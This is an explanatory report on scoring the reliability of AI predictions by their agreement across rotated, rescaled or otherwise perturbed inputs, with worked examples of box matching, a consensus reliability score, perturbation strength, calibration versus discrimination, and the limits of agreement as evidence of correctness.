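# Agreement across perturbed inputs as a reliability score for AI predictions

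## What does it mean to judge a prediction by whether it survives changes to the input?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text and replies in text. When asked to mark anything abnormal on a brain scan, it can reply with the coordinates of a box around a lesion, an area of damaged or diseased tissue. A doctor can't tell from the box alone whether the finding is real. One quick check is to rotate the scan by a few degrees and run the model again. The new box should cover the same tissue if the first one marked a real lesion, but will often land somewhere else if the first was spurious. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea in *Dynamic Decision Learning*. They run a model on seven rotated, rescaled or flipped copies of each scan and give every box a reliability score based on how often, and how exactly, it reappears.

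Checks of this kind estimate how far to trust a single AI prediction when the right answer isn't available. They work for class labels, mouse clicks and written answers as well as boxes. They require extra computation because the model has to run several times, but they don't require access to its internals, so an outsider can apply them to a closed commercial system.

A *perturbation* is a controlled change to an input that should leave the right answer unchanged or change it in a known way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) express both cases in symbols in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*. Let Y₀ be the right answer for an image and T a transformation such as a rotation. If the task is to name what the image shows, the right answer after the transformation is still Y₀. If the task is to outline an organ, the right answer becomes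 T(Y₀), because the outline turns with the picture. Boxes and clicks also move with the picture, so anyone comparing them has to undo the rotation first.

Written questions can be perturbed too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) reordered the options of multiple-choice finance questions, paraphrased the questions and translated them, none of which should affect the answer. They also negated questions, which should change the answer. A careless paraphrase can alter a question's meaning, so they had another language model check every altered question, and 98.8% passed.

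A *view* is a perturbed copy of the input that the model is run on. Views should stay close to the original, because a large change may make a different answer correct. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), a method that perturbs an image while keeping the question about it fixed, uses a single small perturbation size for this reason.

An *agreement score* measures how similar a model's predictions are across versions of one input. Pitas and Arbel (2024) give about the simplest example in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*. An image classifier sees three altered copies of a photograph and outputs "giraffe" twice and "gorilla" once, which gives roughly 66.6% confidence in "giraffe". A single run would have produced only one label, with no sign of this disagreement.

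The score is calculated without the correct answer, which makes it useful on unlabelled data. This is also its main weakness, since a model can return the same wrong answer every time. Zhang and colleagues sort predictions into four groups by consistency and correctness. The consistent but incorrect group is the problem, because a *stable error*, a wrong prediction that stays the same across views or samples, gets the same high score as a dependable correct answer.

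### Where disagreement comes from

Much of the literature uses the word "consistency" for several different things. A formula from Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, helps to separate them. They write the output of a language model as

y = f(P(x, θ))

where x is the input and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. P is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and f is the decoding procedure, which picks tokens according to those probabilities.

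Running the model on several views varies x. *Resampling* draws several random outputs from a model on the same input, so x and θ stay fixed and any variation comes from the randomness in f. Using different models varies θ. The same prediction can look reliable under one of these comparisons and unreliable under another. For example, if decoding always takes the most probable token, resampling returns identical outputs and agreement is always perfect, but the model may still predict a different box when the image is slightly rotated.

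When decoding is random, answers to two versions of an input can differ because the input changed or because of random sampling. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in vision-language models, uses two independent sets of ten answers to the same clean input as its baseline for sampling noise. Changes to the image raised the uncertainty scores above that baseline in 112 of 168 test settings, changes to the text did so in 61 or 62 of 120, and cross-modal changes, which concern image and text together, did so in only 10 to 14 of 40. In the remaining settings, sampling noise alone could account for the effect. Attributing a result to changed inputs therefore requires either a baseline that resamples the unchanged input the same number of times or decoding with the randomness switched off.

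*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues for bringing in a second model because a model's own outputs reveal how confident it is but not whether that confidence is warranted. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its cross-model measure did better than the spread of a single model's outputs in 14 of 15 comparisons of how well each identified questions to pass to a stronger model. Two models can still agree on a wrong answer, however. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that a shared bias, a memorised shortcut or a preference for options in a certain position can each produce such agreement, both among one model's samples and between models.

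### Ranking predictions and stating their accuracy

To test an agreement score, a researcher needs labelled data and a measure of how good each prediction was. In *localisation*, a model predicts where something is, as a box or a point. Predicted boxes are usually scored by *IoU* (intersection over union), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 to 1 and is strict, since two boxes of equal size that overlap by half have an IoU of only one third.

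*Mean average precision* summarizes a detector's performance on a whole dataset. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box reaches a chosen threshold, and precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that the measure averages precision over different cut-offs on the detector's own scores, then takes the mean over classes of object. The IoU threshold can decide which method looks better. Li and colleagues combined boxes from resampled outputs and, separately, boxes from views of the same scans. With their smallest model, the boxes combined from views scored higher at a threshold of 0.25 (0.319 to 0.274) but lower at 0.75 (0.042 to 0.052).

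A reliability score can be good in two different ways. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. *Calibration* is how closely the score matches the observed accuracy of the predictions that receive it. For example, if a calibrated classifier gives each input in a set a 40% probability of belonging to a class, about 40% of those inputs belong to it (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*).

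Suppose a model draws ten boxes whose IoUs with the true boxes run from 0.20 to 0.65 in steps of 0.05, and an agreement score overestimates each IoU by exactly 0.30. The scores run from 0.50 to 0.95 and rank the boxes perfectly. If an IoU of at least 0.5 counts as correct, the four correct boxes have the four highest scores. But a user who accepts every box scoring above 0.69, expecting IoUs of about 0.7 or better, gets six boxes with IoUs from 0.40 to 0.65, two of which are incorrect.

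Different measures see different parts of this:

| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | The probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one; 0.5 is chance | 1.0 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely score and IoU follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Mean absolute error | The average size of the gap between score and IoU | 0.30 |

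Adding a constant to every score changes neither AUROC nor correlation, so neither measure reveals the fault. Subtracting 0.30 from every score corrects it here, but finding that figure requires labelled examples, and the same figure may not work on other data.

The opposite fault, where scores match average accuracy but don't separate right predictions from wrong ones, is harder to fix. If all ten boxes get a score of 0.40, the share that is correct at the 0.5 threshold, the score is exactly right for the group but doesn't help anyone choose which boxes to accept, and the AUROC is 0.5. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Many popular techniques for improving calibration made discrimination worse, because they brought average confidence into line with average accuracy but left right and wrong predictions less well separated.

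The choice of perturbation can also favour AUROC over calibration, or the reverse. Pitas and Arbel tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Elastic deformation, which stretches parts of the picture, gave an AUROC of about 0.90 for all three, compared with about 0.88 for rotation. But rotation had a lower expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bands of similar confidence. The error was between 0.027 and 0.035 for rotation and between 0.042 and 0.058 for elastic deformation.

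A more basic reason not to read raw agreement as a probability of being right is that the agreement produced by random guessing depends on the number of possible answers. The most common guess would have a share of about one quarter or more on a question with four options, but close to zero on one with a thousand. Ding therefore treats agreement as a score to check against the truth. The standard baseline for this check is *maximum softmax probability*, the probability a classifier gives its top class in a single run. This baseline needs no extra runs, so agreement is worth the additional computation only if it performs better.

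### One prediction and a whole dataset

The average agreement score can accurately estimate how often a model is right across a dataset even when the individual scores are useless for deciding whether to accept a particular box. If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 images and its average agreement score is 0.80, the average equals the true accuracy, but the 200 errors may have the same scores as the correct predictions.

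*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses separate measures for images and models. Each image gets a consistency score, and each model gets a "consistency-accuracy gap", which is its accuracy minus its mean consistency score. The paper uses this gap only as a descriptive flag. A gap of zero does not show that a model is calibrated, because accuracy compares the model's predictions with the truth, while consistency compares them with one another.

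Some dataset-level figures do not take accuracy into account. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports a "flip rate", the percentage of patients for whom a model's diagnosis differs from its baseline diagnosis after a change in presentation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on one type of MRI scan, reversing the image order flipped 11.1% of diagnoses and rewording the prompt flipped 3.3%. These numbers show that presentation affects the model's diagnoses, but they do not give the error rate, because a flip can turn a wrong diagnosis into a right one.

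### Shift and difficulty

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to fit a model or score and the data it is later applied to. Three kinds matter for agreement scores.

Inputs may arrive already corrupted, for example by noise, blur or heavy compression. Researchers often use the same operations to make views, so the two roles are easy to confuse. A tester who perturbs an input on purpose can compare the result with the original. When a photograph arrives corrupted, no clean original is available to the model, and every view is made from the damaged copy.

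Class frequencies may change while the images within each class look the same as before. For example, tumours are common in a specialist hospital's scans but far rarer in general screening. A model trained on the hospital's scans will overestimate how likely tumours are in screening, even if every scan is sharp.

The data may also contain new or rare categories. A classifier with a fixed list of labels will always mislabel inputs from a category missing from the list, even when its predictions agree across views. It can label a rare category correctly, but it has had few examples to learn from.

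Difficulty is separate from shift, because a question can be hard even when the material is entirely familiar. Zhang and colleagues used questions from two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam. Both levels cover the same field in multiple-choice format, but Level 2 requires multi-step quantitative reasoning. If agreement behaves differently at the two levels, the change is much easier to attribute to difficulty than a change between finance and radiology would be. Inputs can also shift without becoming harder, as the screening example shows.

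Many experiments change both the difficulty of the inputs and how unfamiliar they are to the model. Li and colleagues compare BTD, a set of brain scans with three common tumour types, with NOVA, which covers 281 rare conditions and varied scanning methods. They label BTD "easy" and NOVA "hard", but also describe NOVA as a test on data unlike what models have seen. If a score behaves differently on the two sets, we can't tell from the comparison alone whether rarity, scanning method or difficulty is responsible.

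### Origins

The practice grew out of data augmentation, in which developers enlarge a training set with flipped, cropped or rotated copies of its images. *Test-time augmentation* means running a trained model on several altered copies of an input and combining the predictions, usually by averaging. Researchers first used it to raise accuracy, for example in classifying skin lesions. In 2018, Murat Seçkin Ayhan and Philipp Berens used it to estimate uncertainty on photographs of the retina. The same year, Wang and colleagues gave a mathematical account of it in their medical-segmentation paper. They treat a scan as one of many the machine might have taken of the same patient, draw other possible positions and noise at random, and measure how much the predictions vary. In a slice of a fetal brain scan, for instance, the head may point in any direction, so every rotation angle is equally likely.

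Kao, Sen and colleagues (2018) used a similar idea in *Localization-Aware Active Learning for Object Detection* to reduce the human labelling needed to train a detector. They added noise to unlabelled images at six strengths, ran the detector again each time, and averaged the overlap (IoU) between the original box and its counterparts in the noisy images. They called this average localisation stability, and used it to choose training examples, not yet to judge whether a prediction was reliable. Images with unstable boxes went to human labellers, because they expected the detector to learn most from them. Combined with a related measure, this cut the labelled data needed by up to 25%.

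For language models, this approach began with resampling. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples backing the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They reasoned that correct solutions converge on one answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. That assumption holds less well for newer models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in models without changing their parameters. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match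 when reasoning was on.

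## How is agreement turned into a number?

Counting identical answers is enough when a model returns class labels or multiple-choice letters. Boxes are harder to compare because two boxes around the same lesion almost never have identical coordinates, and a model may draw three boxes on one view and two on the next. The basic procedure is the same for both. A user chooses some perturbations, applies them to make the views, and runs the model on each view. The user then maps any predictions that moved with the image back to its original coordinates, pairs predictions from the views with those from the original image, and measures how closely each pair agrees. A formula combines these measurements into one number.

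### Scores for labels

Labels are simpler to compare because they have no coordinates to convert and each image has only one, so two predictions match if their labels are the same. Kalita and Singh define label stability, S, as the share of views on which the classifier keeps the label it gave the original image.

They also record the probability that the classifier gives its top class. Their confidence deviation, D, is the average size of the change in this probability between the original and each view. The consistency score C gives the two parts equal weight:

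C = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − D)

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", keeps that label on five of six views, and changes its top probability by 0.06 on average. The share of views that keep the label, S, is about 0.833. The average change in probability, D, is 0.06, so 1 − D is 0.94. The score C is the mean of S and 1 − D, or about 0.887.

When a score adds two quantities, a good value of one can mask a bad value of the other. D compares top probabilities even when the class has changed, so a switch from 90% "cat" to 90% "dog" counts as no change in confidence. Kalita and Singh deliberately damaged a classifier by randomly disabling units in its final stage, at a rate of 90%, every time it ran. The classifier kept its label on only 24.9% of the views, but its consistency score was 0.477 because the confidence half of the formula raised the score.

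A closed system may return only a label, with no probability attached. Pitas and Arbel therefore start from the share of views that keep the original label, p, but they don't use p itself as the confidence. Their reasoning is geometric. A classifier places each image somewhere in an internal space and draws a boundary between the classes. A perturbation nudges the image around in that space, and p measures how often it stays on its own side. That depends on how far the image is from the boundary compared with the size of the nudges, so a p of 90% under gentle nudges doesn't mean the same as 90% under violent ones. They convert p with the formula

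confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·Φ⁻¹(p)))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and a is a constant fitted on labelled images. If p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28. With a = 0.1 the confidence comes out at 53%, with a = 1 at 78%, and with a = 10 at over 99.9%. All three values of a were in the range that Pitas and Arbel searched. The same agreement can thus mean almost anything until somebody fits a, and fitting it takes labels (they used 1,000 images for each of the two CIFAR collections).

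When every view keeps the label, p is 1 and Φ⁻¹(p) is infinite, so the formula gives a confidence of exactly 1 whatever the value of a. Fitting a therefore can't lower the confidence of a wrong label that every view keeps.

The formula also assumes that a perturbation moves every image by a similar amount in the internal space. Pitas and Arbel found that random pixel noise violates this assumption more than rotation does, which they say partly explains why noise gave worse confidence values.

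### Returning boxes to the original image

Dynamic Decision Learning, the brain-scan method that opened this report, gives the most detailed procedure for boxes. Li and colleagues make their seven views by rotating the image up to 3 degrees either way, enlarging or shrinking it by a tenth, shifting it up to 20 pixels, and flipping it horizontally. The model gets the same written instruction with every view.

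Each box is then mapped back to the original image by reversing the change made to the view. If the view was shifted 20 pixels to the right, the inverse subtracts 20 from the box's horizontal coordinates. If the view was enlarged by a factor of 1.1, the inverse divides the box's coordinates by 1.1. Reversing a horizontal flip also swaps the box's left and right edges. In an image 500 pixels wide, a box running from 100 to 160 in the flipped view runs from 340 to 400 in the original.

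Shifts, flips and changes of scale can be undone exactly, but rotation can't, because models normally use upright boxes. Turning such a box back by 3 degrees produces a tilted rectangle, and the usual remedy is to draw the smallest upright box that encloses it, which is always bigger. *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (2021) discusses the same problem in training data, where developers who rotate labelled pictures must also rotate the labels. It calls the remedy the "largest box" method and cites an analysis that found it robust only below about 3 degrees. Li and colleagues use rotations up to that limit.

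Even a 3-degree rotation noticeably lowers the IoU. If a model boxes a round lesion perfectly in both the original and the rotated picture, and the second box is rotated back and enclosed in an upright box, the IoU with the original box is only 0.91. For an oval lesion four times as long as it is wide, lying parallel to the edge of the picture, the IoU is about 0.81. Rotating by larger angles and using upright boxes will therefore produce disagreement caused by the geometry, not the model.

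### Deciding which boxes belong together

Once all the boxes are in one coordinate system, the next step is to decide which ones to compare with each other. Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* that this step distinguishes detection from classification. Class probabilities from several runs can simply be averaged, but averaging boxes around two different objects produces a box that fits neither object.

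Li and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning the members of one group to the members of another at the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing two boxes is 1 − IoU. Suppose the original image has boxes A and B, a view has boxes 1 and 2, and their overlaps (IoU) are as follows:

| | View box 1 | View box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original box A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Original box B | 0.55 | 0.07 |

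A greedy method would take the best pair first, A with 1, and leave B with box 2, which it barely overlaps, for a total cost of 0.40 + 0.93 = 1.33. The Hungarian algorithm minimizes the total cost, so it pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95. This pairing is correct if both boxes shifted slightly to the left in the view, which would produce these overlaps.

Each box can be matched only once. If the model draws five overlapping boxes around one spot in a single view, that spot still gets only one match from that view, so duplicate boxes within a view don't count as agreement between views.

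The algorithm will pair boxes that lie far apart if nothing better is left, so the user also has to set a minimum overlap. Li and colleagues set it at an IoU of 0.1, which two boxes of equal size reach when they share 18% of their area. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) grouped boxes only at an IoU of 0.95 or more, because a limit of 0.8 often merged boxes around different objects in cluttered scenes. With the stricter limit, the boxes around a single object often ended up in several groups. A low limit is less risky on a scan with one or two lesions than in a street full of parked cars.

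The choice of grouping method affects how useful the score is. Miller and colleagues ran a detector 20 times on each image with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, so the model varied while the image stayed the same. They then grouped the resulting boxes in several ways and measured how well the uncertainty of each group separated correct detections from incorrect ones. Every method grouped the same runs, so any difference between them came from the grouping. The best version of the Hungarian method had an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.880 for a clustering method that finds dense patches of box corners and 0.865 for the ordinary detector without repeated runs. A poor grouping method can therefore lose about half of the improvement from repeated runs. But a simpler rule, which adds each box to the closest existing group if the IoU is at least 0.95, reached 0.894, so the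 Hungarian algorithm is hardly essential.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests the same, although they measured the accuracy of merged boxes rather than the quality of a score. Hungarian matching did best at the strict IoU threshold of 0.75 for all four model sizes, but a clustering method did better at 0.25 and 0.50 for the smallest model.

Mouse clicks are points and have no area to overlap, so scores for clicks rely on distances or on votes for regions of the screen.

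### The consensus reliability score

Li and colleagues give each box in the original image a consensus reliability score, σ. With M views, n of which contain a match for the box,

σ = 0.6 × (1 + n)/(M + 1) + 0.4 × (mean IoU of the n matches)

The left-hand term measures recurrence, which is the share of all M + 1 images in which the box appears, where the extra 1 is the original image. The right-hand term measures exactness, which is how closely the box is reproduced when it reappears. Recurrence carries more weight than exactness.

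The actual method uses seven views. If six of them contain a match and the mean IoU of those six is 0.8, the recurrence share is 7/8, or 0.875, and the score is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.845. If no view contains a match, the overlap term is undefined because there is no IoU to average. Setting it to zero gives the lowest possible score, 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.075, which the box gets only because it appeared once.

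Some other combinations show how the formula behaves:

| Views with a match (of 7) | Mean IoU of the matches | Recurrence term | Overlap term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.320 | 0.845 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.150 | 0.360 | 0.510 |
| 0 | none | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |

A score of 0.70 can describe a box that appears in every view but moves between them, or one that is missing from most views but doesn't move when it appears. A doctor might want to treat these cases differently, because the first suggests that something is there but the model can't place it, while the second raises the question of whether anything is there. Reporting the two terms separately would keep that information.

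Because of the averaging, an extra match can, oddly, lower a box's score. A box with one match at an IoU of 0.9 scores 0.51. If a second view also contains a match, but at an IoU of only 0.1, the mean overlap drops to 0.5 and the score falls to 0.425. Averaging over all seven views, with zero overlap for each miss, would prevent this.

The formula doesn't use the true location of the lesion. It measures only how much the model's own boxes overlap with each other, so a consistent error, such as the same box around a healthy blood vessel in all eight images, scores 1. Li and colleagues do use labels at an earlier stage, when they choose the wording of the instruction using 100 labelled scans from each dataset.

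Because the original image is the reference, only boxes drawn on it get a score. If the model misses a lesion there but finds it in all seven views, the lesion gets no score, even though the views agree completely. The instruction also lets the model answer "no target" when it finds nothing abnormal, and the method doesn't score that answer. So the score can help a doctor decide which marked spots to believe, but not whether a scan with no marks deserves another look. Methods that group boxes from all runs without a reference, such as the one Miller and colleagues use, can recover a lesion missed in the original, but they also admit more spurious boxes because any run can introduce one.

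### Choosing the perturbations

The score also depends on the choice of perturbations. A useful perturbation preserves the correct answer but affects the model enough to expose an unreliable prediction. If it moves the target, it must also be reversible.

Whether a change preserves the answer depends on the task. A horizontal flip is harmless when the task is to draw a box around a lesion, because the predicted box can be flipped back. But it reverses the answer to "which side is the lesion on?" and makes the text on a screenshot unreadable. A 20-pixel shift is harmless when the target is in the middle of the picture but can push a target at the edge out of the frame.

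Kalita and Singh tested this condition for their six perturbations by showing a vision-language model 360 perturbed photographs and 60 untouched ones, without the labels. The model assigned all 420 to their original class. This is reassuring for photographs of cats and ships, but they did not check their retinal scans, where a small change in texture might matter more, and no human looked at the images.

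Changing an image's brightness, contrast or sharpness doesn't move anything in it, so bounding boxes can be compared without undoing the perturbation. Elastic deformation gave Pitas and Arbel their best AUROC on CIFAR-10 labels, but it bends the straight sides of a box, so there is no clean way to undo it when scoring boxes.

The requirement that a perturbation should move the model is harder to judge by eye. Kalita and Singh audited their perturbations by measuring two things for each: how far it changed the pixels, as a distance between the original and the altered image, and how often it flipped the predicted label. They averaged over four image classifiers whose main layers had been trained on a large photograph collection. The results for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, and for a set of retinal scans 28 pixels wide were:

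| Perturbation | CIFAR-10: pixel distance | CIFAR-10: labels flipped | Retinal scans: pixel distance | Retinal scans: labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness up by a tenth | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Slight random noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast up by a tenth | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
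| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the brightness change altered the pixels about twice as much as JPEG compression but flipped only 2.8% of labels, compared with 21.7% for JPEG. The size of a pixel change is evidently a poor predictor of its effect on a classifier. Resolution probably explains part of the JPEG result. The researchers compressed the small pictures before enlarging them sevenfold for the classifiers, which enlarged the compression marks too. In two collections of bigger photographs, 96 and 150 pixels wide, JPEG flipped only 5.1% and 3.2% of labels. But resolution can't be the only factor, because the retinal scans are the smallest images of all and JPEG barely altered them.

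The zeros for rotation occur because the rotation left the images unchanged. The software rotated each image by copying the nearest old pixel into each new position. In an image 28 pixels wide, a turn of 2 degrees moves even the outermost pixels by slightly less than half a pixel, so the nearest old pixel is always the one already there. At 32 pixels, the outermost pixels move by slightly more than half a pixel, and the image changes. The rotated retinal scans were therefore exact copies of the originals, so every prediction got one guaranteed vote of agreement out of six, which readers could not have detected from the scores alone.

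A few perturbations can also dominate the average. JPEG compression accounts for about 42% of all the flips on CIFAR-10, and noise and blur together account for about 79% of those on the retinal scans. The choice of perturbations also affects which models look most consistent, so scores from two papers are hardly comparable unless the perturbations match. Kalita and Singh ranked their classifiers by average consistency using all six perturbations, then again using fewer. The rank correlation with the full set (1 means the same order) averaged 0.44 with one perturbation, 0.68 with three and 0.88 with five.

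### How strong should they be?

If a perturbation is too weak, no prediction changes, and the score can't separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones. Pitas and Arbel came close to this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with only two altered copies per picture. With random noise, the AUROC for four classifiers was between 0.508 and 0.529, hardly better than chance. With rotation, it was between 0.585 and 0.659.

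Perturbing inputs too strongly is just as harmful, because it changes correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Kalita and Singh applied their six perturbations at five strengths to 14 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC of the consistency score fell from 0.903 at the mildest strength to 0.755 at the strongest. When they used a separate set of images to choose the strength, they selected the mildest in 40 of 42 runs. They tried nothing milder, so the best strength may be lower still.

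Tuning the strength is also risky if the user checks only one measure of quality. Pitas and Arbel tuned the noise and the conversion formula together for high accuracy and low calibration error on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. One classifier's calibration error fell from 0.165 to 0.010, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.538.

When the perturbation is very strong, agreement becomes a bad sign. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains vision-language models to state how confident they are in what they see, which requires a training signal that shows whether a description really comes from the image. To get this signal, it hides a random 80% of the image and measures how much the model's word probabilities change. A large change counts in the model's favour, because a model that was using the image should react when most of it is gone. If the probabilities barely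 change, the model was probably guessing from language patterns. Agreement earns a high score after a 3-degree rotation but not here, because the masked image no longer supports the answer.

Their comparison of perturbations shows how sensitive such a signal is to strength. They retrained a model with four billion parameters under each option and tested the confidence it then stated:

| Perturbation during training | AUROC | Calibration error |
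|---|---|---|
| Hide 20% of the image | 0.688 | 0.188 |
| Hide 50% | 0.711 | 0.151 |
| Hide 80% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Hide 100% | 0.722 | 0.142 |
| Heavy blur | 0.758 | 0.105 |
| Heavy noise | 0.749 | 0.110 |
| Crop to the centre | 0.706 | 0.148 |

Hiding too little left the model with enough information to work with, and hiding everything was worse than hiding 80%. Heavy blur and noise came close to the best result. Cropping did poorly, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the main object usually remaining in the centre. These numbers can't be applied to agreement scores, where a view with 80% of the lesion hidden would be worthless. But both these results and those of Kalita and Singh show that perturbation strength has to be tested on labelled data for the intended use, since neither milder nor stronger perturbations are better in general.

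### What it costs

A score based on M views takes M + 1 runs of the model for every input, or eight runs per scan for Li and colleagues. They process all eight images in one batch, so the wait need not be eight times as long, but the method still takes eight times as much computation, which they name as its remaining limitation.

Computing an agreement score can slow prediction by a factor larger than the number of runs. Kalita and Singh's score takes seven runs per image, but the measured slowdown on a laptop graphics processor was between 7.9 and 15.2 times, depending on the classifier. The slowdown was largest for MobileNetV2, a network designed to be small and fast, presumably because preparing the altered images takes a bigger share of the time when the model is quick.

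Using fewer views makes the score coarser. With seven views, the recurrence term in Li and colleagues' formula can take only eight values, and with two copies per picture, Pitas and Arbel had only four possible levels of confidence. Going from 10 copies to 50 consistently improved their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the actual outcome. But 50 paid queries per photograph is expensive for anyone using a commercial service. Xiao and colleagues avoid repeated queries by doing the extra computation during training. Their masked image adds about 15 seconds to a 140-second training step for a model with eight billion parameters, roughly 11%, and the finished model outputs its confidence in a single run.

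## Why should agreement indicate correctness, and what does it add to ordinary confidence?

Agreement is evidence of correctness if the right answer stays the same across views while wrong answers differ. Suppose a classifier choosing among ten classes is right on 60% of views, and its errors fall at random among the nine wrong classes. If the errors on two views are independent, the classifier gives the right label on both 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and the same wrong label on both only 1.8% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 9). When the two labels match, they are therefore right about 95% of the time, compared with 60% for a single label.

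Both assumptions matter. If every error falls on the same wrong class, as when a classifier mistakes huskies for wolves, two views share a wrong label 16% of the time and a match is right only 69% of the time. If the errors also aren't independent, and the classifier always gives both views of a photograph the same label, every pair matches and a match is right 60% of the time, no better than a single run.

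Views of one photograph all go through the same model, so their errors are never fully independent. Agreement can still indicate correctness if correct predictions tend to change less under perturbation than wrong ones. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) gives an example of two photographs that received the same top probability from a classifier. Under a flip, a blur, a change of contrast and similar perturbations, the probabilities fluctuated for the misclassified photograph but stayed fairly steady for the correctly classified one. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) reports the same tendency across several image collections.

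In a later paper, *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) explain that such a check tries to estimate the classifier's accuracy on one scene, over all the photographs a camera might have taken of it from other angles or in other light. Ordinary accuracy is an average over many different scenes. Altered views of the input image can stand in for those photographs. But measuring accuracy also requires the true label, which nobody has, so they use the classifier's average probability for its chosen class instead. If the classifier is wrong about the scene from every angle, this substitute will be wrong too.

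### What agreement cannot detect

For any set of numerical predictions of the same quantity, the average squared error equals the square of the average error (the squared bias) plus the variance, which measures how far the predictions spread around their own mean. Suppose the left edge of a lesion is at pixel 100, and predictions from three views place it at 118, 120 and 122 after correcting for any movement of the image. The average squared error is about 402.7, of which 400 is squared bias and 2.7 is variance. An agreement score depends only on the variance, so here it reflects less than 1% of the average squared error.

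Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make this argument about uncertainty estimates in general. One of their examples is an ensemble, a group of networks that differ only in random details of training such as their starting values. They trained it on points from a curve that is hard to learn on the left and easy on the right. On the left, the networks missed the true curve but differed little from one another, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty about its own fit was low where that fit was worst. The networks had all been trained with the same methods for keeping the fitted curve simple, which shifted their predictions away from the true curve in the same direction.

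Another experiment by Jiménez and colleagues shows that agreement can also miss part of the variance. They drew 20 fresh training sets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across these networks than across an ensemble trained on one set, because the ensemble's training data is fixed. The same reasoning applies to views, where both the training data and the trained network are fixed. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty and checking for bias separately, with labelled data or expert knowledge.

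### From stability to the chance of being right

Bayes' rule shows how much a stable prediction is worth. Count a prediction as stable if every view gives the same label, and suppose that 90% of correct predictions and 30% of wrong ones are stable. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 images, 810 of its correct predictions are stable, and so are 30 of its 100 errors. A stable prediction is then correct in 810 cases out of 840, or 96%. For a model with accuracy *a*, the general formula is

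P(correct given stable) = 0.9*a* / (0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*))

The table applies it to less accurate models, and the last row also doubles the share of wrong predictions that are stable.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong predictions that are stable | Stable predictions that are correct | Unstable predictions that are correct | All predictions that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 96% | 56% | 84% |
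| 50% | 30% | 75% | 13% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 43% | 3% | 42% |
| 20% | 60% | 27% | 6% | 66% |

In the top three rows only the accuracy changes. Correct predictions are three times as likely to be stable as wrong ones, so the score ranks them equally well in each row, with an AUROC of 0.80. This is because the AUROC of a yes-or-no score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two stability rates. But the score does not stay calibrated. A user who learned on easy images that stable predictions are 96% reliable will greatly overestimate their reliability on images where the figure is 43%. To correct this, the user needs only an estimate of the model's accuracy on the new images to put into the formula.

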